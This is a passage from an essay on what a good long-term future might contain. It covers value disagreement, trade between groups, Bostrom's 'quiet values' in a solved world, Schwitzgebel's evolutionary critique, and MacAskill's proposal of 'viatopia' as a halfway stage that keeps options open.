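Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, considers whether people might reach a very good future by aiming for it, even if few possible futures are that good. Similarly, very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. The essay's arguments persuaded him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, and he later settled on 5% to 10%.

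He and Moorhouse doubt that nearly everyone will come to agree on what is good. People with different values agree today about health and wealth largely because these causes of wellbeing help with almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of both, disagreements about the constituents of wellbeing will matter more. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might be uniform bliss with hardly any wishes or relationships, which a hedonist could welcome and an objective list theorist would consider a disaster.

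MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between groups with different values. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The minority could take the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom could also agree to create a society whose members have both.

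Trade could fail in several ways. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will have the right values. A majority could ban something that only a minority considers important. People could also make threats. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover gave up some resources. Even a few threats carried out could cancel much of the good that trade had done.

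Non-material goods are also hard to protect through trade. Trade can protect a good only if somebody still wants it, so if everyone has forgotten about play, nobody will bargain for it. People also can't buy friendship or, as Margaret Reid's test implies, pay someone else to have it for them. A minority that valued friendship could bargain for free evenings and somewhere to meet, but its members would still have to make friends with one another.

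A good that nobody values for its own sake might still survive because it is useful, but people usually produce less of something when they want it only as a means. In Forethought's essay, Alice wants to own as many books as possible, while Bob buys them only to be well read, so Alice will end up with far more books. Similarly, an employer who provides shared lunches because they raise output will stop adding to them when output stops rising.

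### Values hidden by more urgent ones

The missing parts discussed so far are things that people today could name if asked. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a "solved world" in which technology can do nearly everything and nobody needs human effort. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, he compares the things we have to do, such as earning the rent, to the exoskeleton that gives an insect its shape, and asks what would give our lives a shape without them.

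Part of his answer is that people could set themselves goals with rules attached, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Other people could also give us real reasons to act. If a friend wants you to do something yourself, having a machine do it won't satisfy her. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech that, however good, may disappoint the couple if the speaker put no thought into it.

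Bostrom also thinks there may be "quiet values" that we hardly notice. Hunger, injustice and pain demand our attention and can keep us from noticing these values, much as the sun keeps us from seeing the stars during the day. If people dealt with all of these problems, they might notice subtler reasons for doing things. His examples include honouring one's ancestors, upholding traditions and giving one's life or relationships a beautiful shape.

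If quiet values exist, no list we write today can be complete. People can discover the value of something they have always had by losing it, as Tolstoy's Pierre learned the value of eating when the French took his food away. Quiet values would be harder to find, because we would first have to remove our most urgent problems.

Bostrom suspects that such values exist but doesn't try to prove it. We can't yet check by observation, because urgent needs would hide these values and no society has ever met them all. His own examples aren't very well hidden, since they come from communities that aren't rich. Families in Vanuatu exchange pigs and woven mats at ceremonies, and people in Kiryas Joel put great effort into keeping up their traditions. The best candidates would be values that nobody can name yet, so we can't give examples of them.

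Again, how much we lose by leaving out quiet values depends on how the parts combine. Bostrom expects quiet values to deserve more weight as urgent needs disappear. If values add up, a list with today's weights might therefore be nearly right for us but badly wrong for our descendants. If values multiply, and we score close to zero on even one quiet value, our own lives already lack nearly all the value they could have. That is hard to believe of a good evening. Someone who thinks values multiply could reply that the evening is good, but that far better ones are possible.

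The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, doubts that the world will ever be "solved" in Bostrom's sense. He argues that Bostrom pays too little attention to things that technology can't provide for everyone, such as coming first or controlling other people. He also argues that once some beings copy themselves and pass on their traits, those that multiply fastest will fill the available space. Even someone with no interest in reproducing will then have to compete with them, since many other superintelligences may have different plans for the same resources.

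Schwitzgebel doesn't expect this competition to be mainly hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation and might favour loyalty, kindness or artistic taste. If he is right, future people will have plenty to strive for, and boredom will be less of a threat than Bostrom fears. But urgent needs would never go away, so nobody would see any quiet values clearly. His argument gives no reason to think these values don't exist. It also resembles Bostrom's own 2004 argument about competition between uploads.

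### Somewhere to stop and look around

If we can't write a complete list, we could try to reach a position from which later people can correct ours. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a halfway stage that puts society on course for a near-best future even though nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

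MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it. Past generations were sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, but their descendants found many of those visions appalling. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". He thinks this approach would leave us without a way to set priorities if superintelligent AI brought many huge problems at once.

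His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. People should also be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win out over time, and a wide variety of futures should remain possible.

Stephen Cave, a Cambridge philosopher writing for the DeepMind Institute, agrees with MacAskill about the need for humility but gives visions of utopia a larger role. In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), he argues that averting an apocalypse isn't enough and that we have to decide which changes we want. The two approaches could work together. A society that kept its options open would still need people to imagine what to do with them, and someone who reads several visions of utopia may notice what is missing from all of them.

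MacAskill's list leaves out friendship and play, which makes it much less likely than a detailed utopia to commit people to a mistake about them. But a society could have everything on the list while its members were lonely. Viatopia describes where a society is heading, so it doesn't guarantee that people live well along the way. That would matter a great deal if the intermediate state lasted for centuries.

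People can also correct an omission only if they notice it, and even a society that was excellent at debating its values could miss a gradual decline in shared meals. Its members might have changed their own preferences so that they were content without company. Their reflection would then start from these adaptive preferences, and better arguments might not help.

Keeping options open therefore requires different things for different goods. To keep the option of settling another galaxy, people mainly have to avoid using the galaxy up or giving it away. To keep the option of a way of life, some people probably have to go on living it, because much of what they know is tacit and their children learn it by joining in. They would also need to be free to leave, and outsiders free to join, so that some people could compare it with another way of life from experience. If later generations wanted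 to bring back family dinners, a library of recipes and films would help them less than a few thousand families who still ate together.
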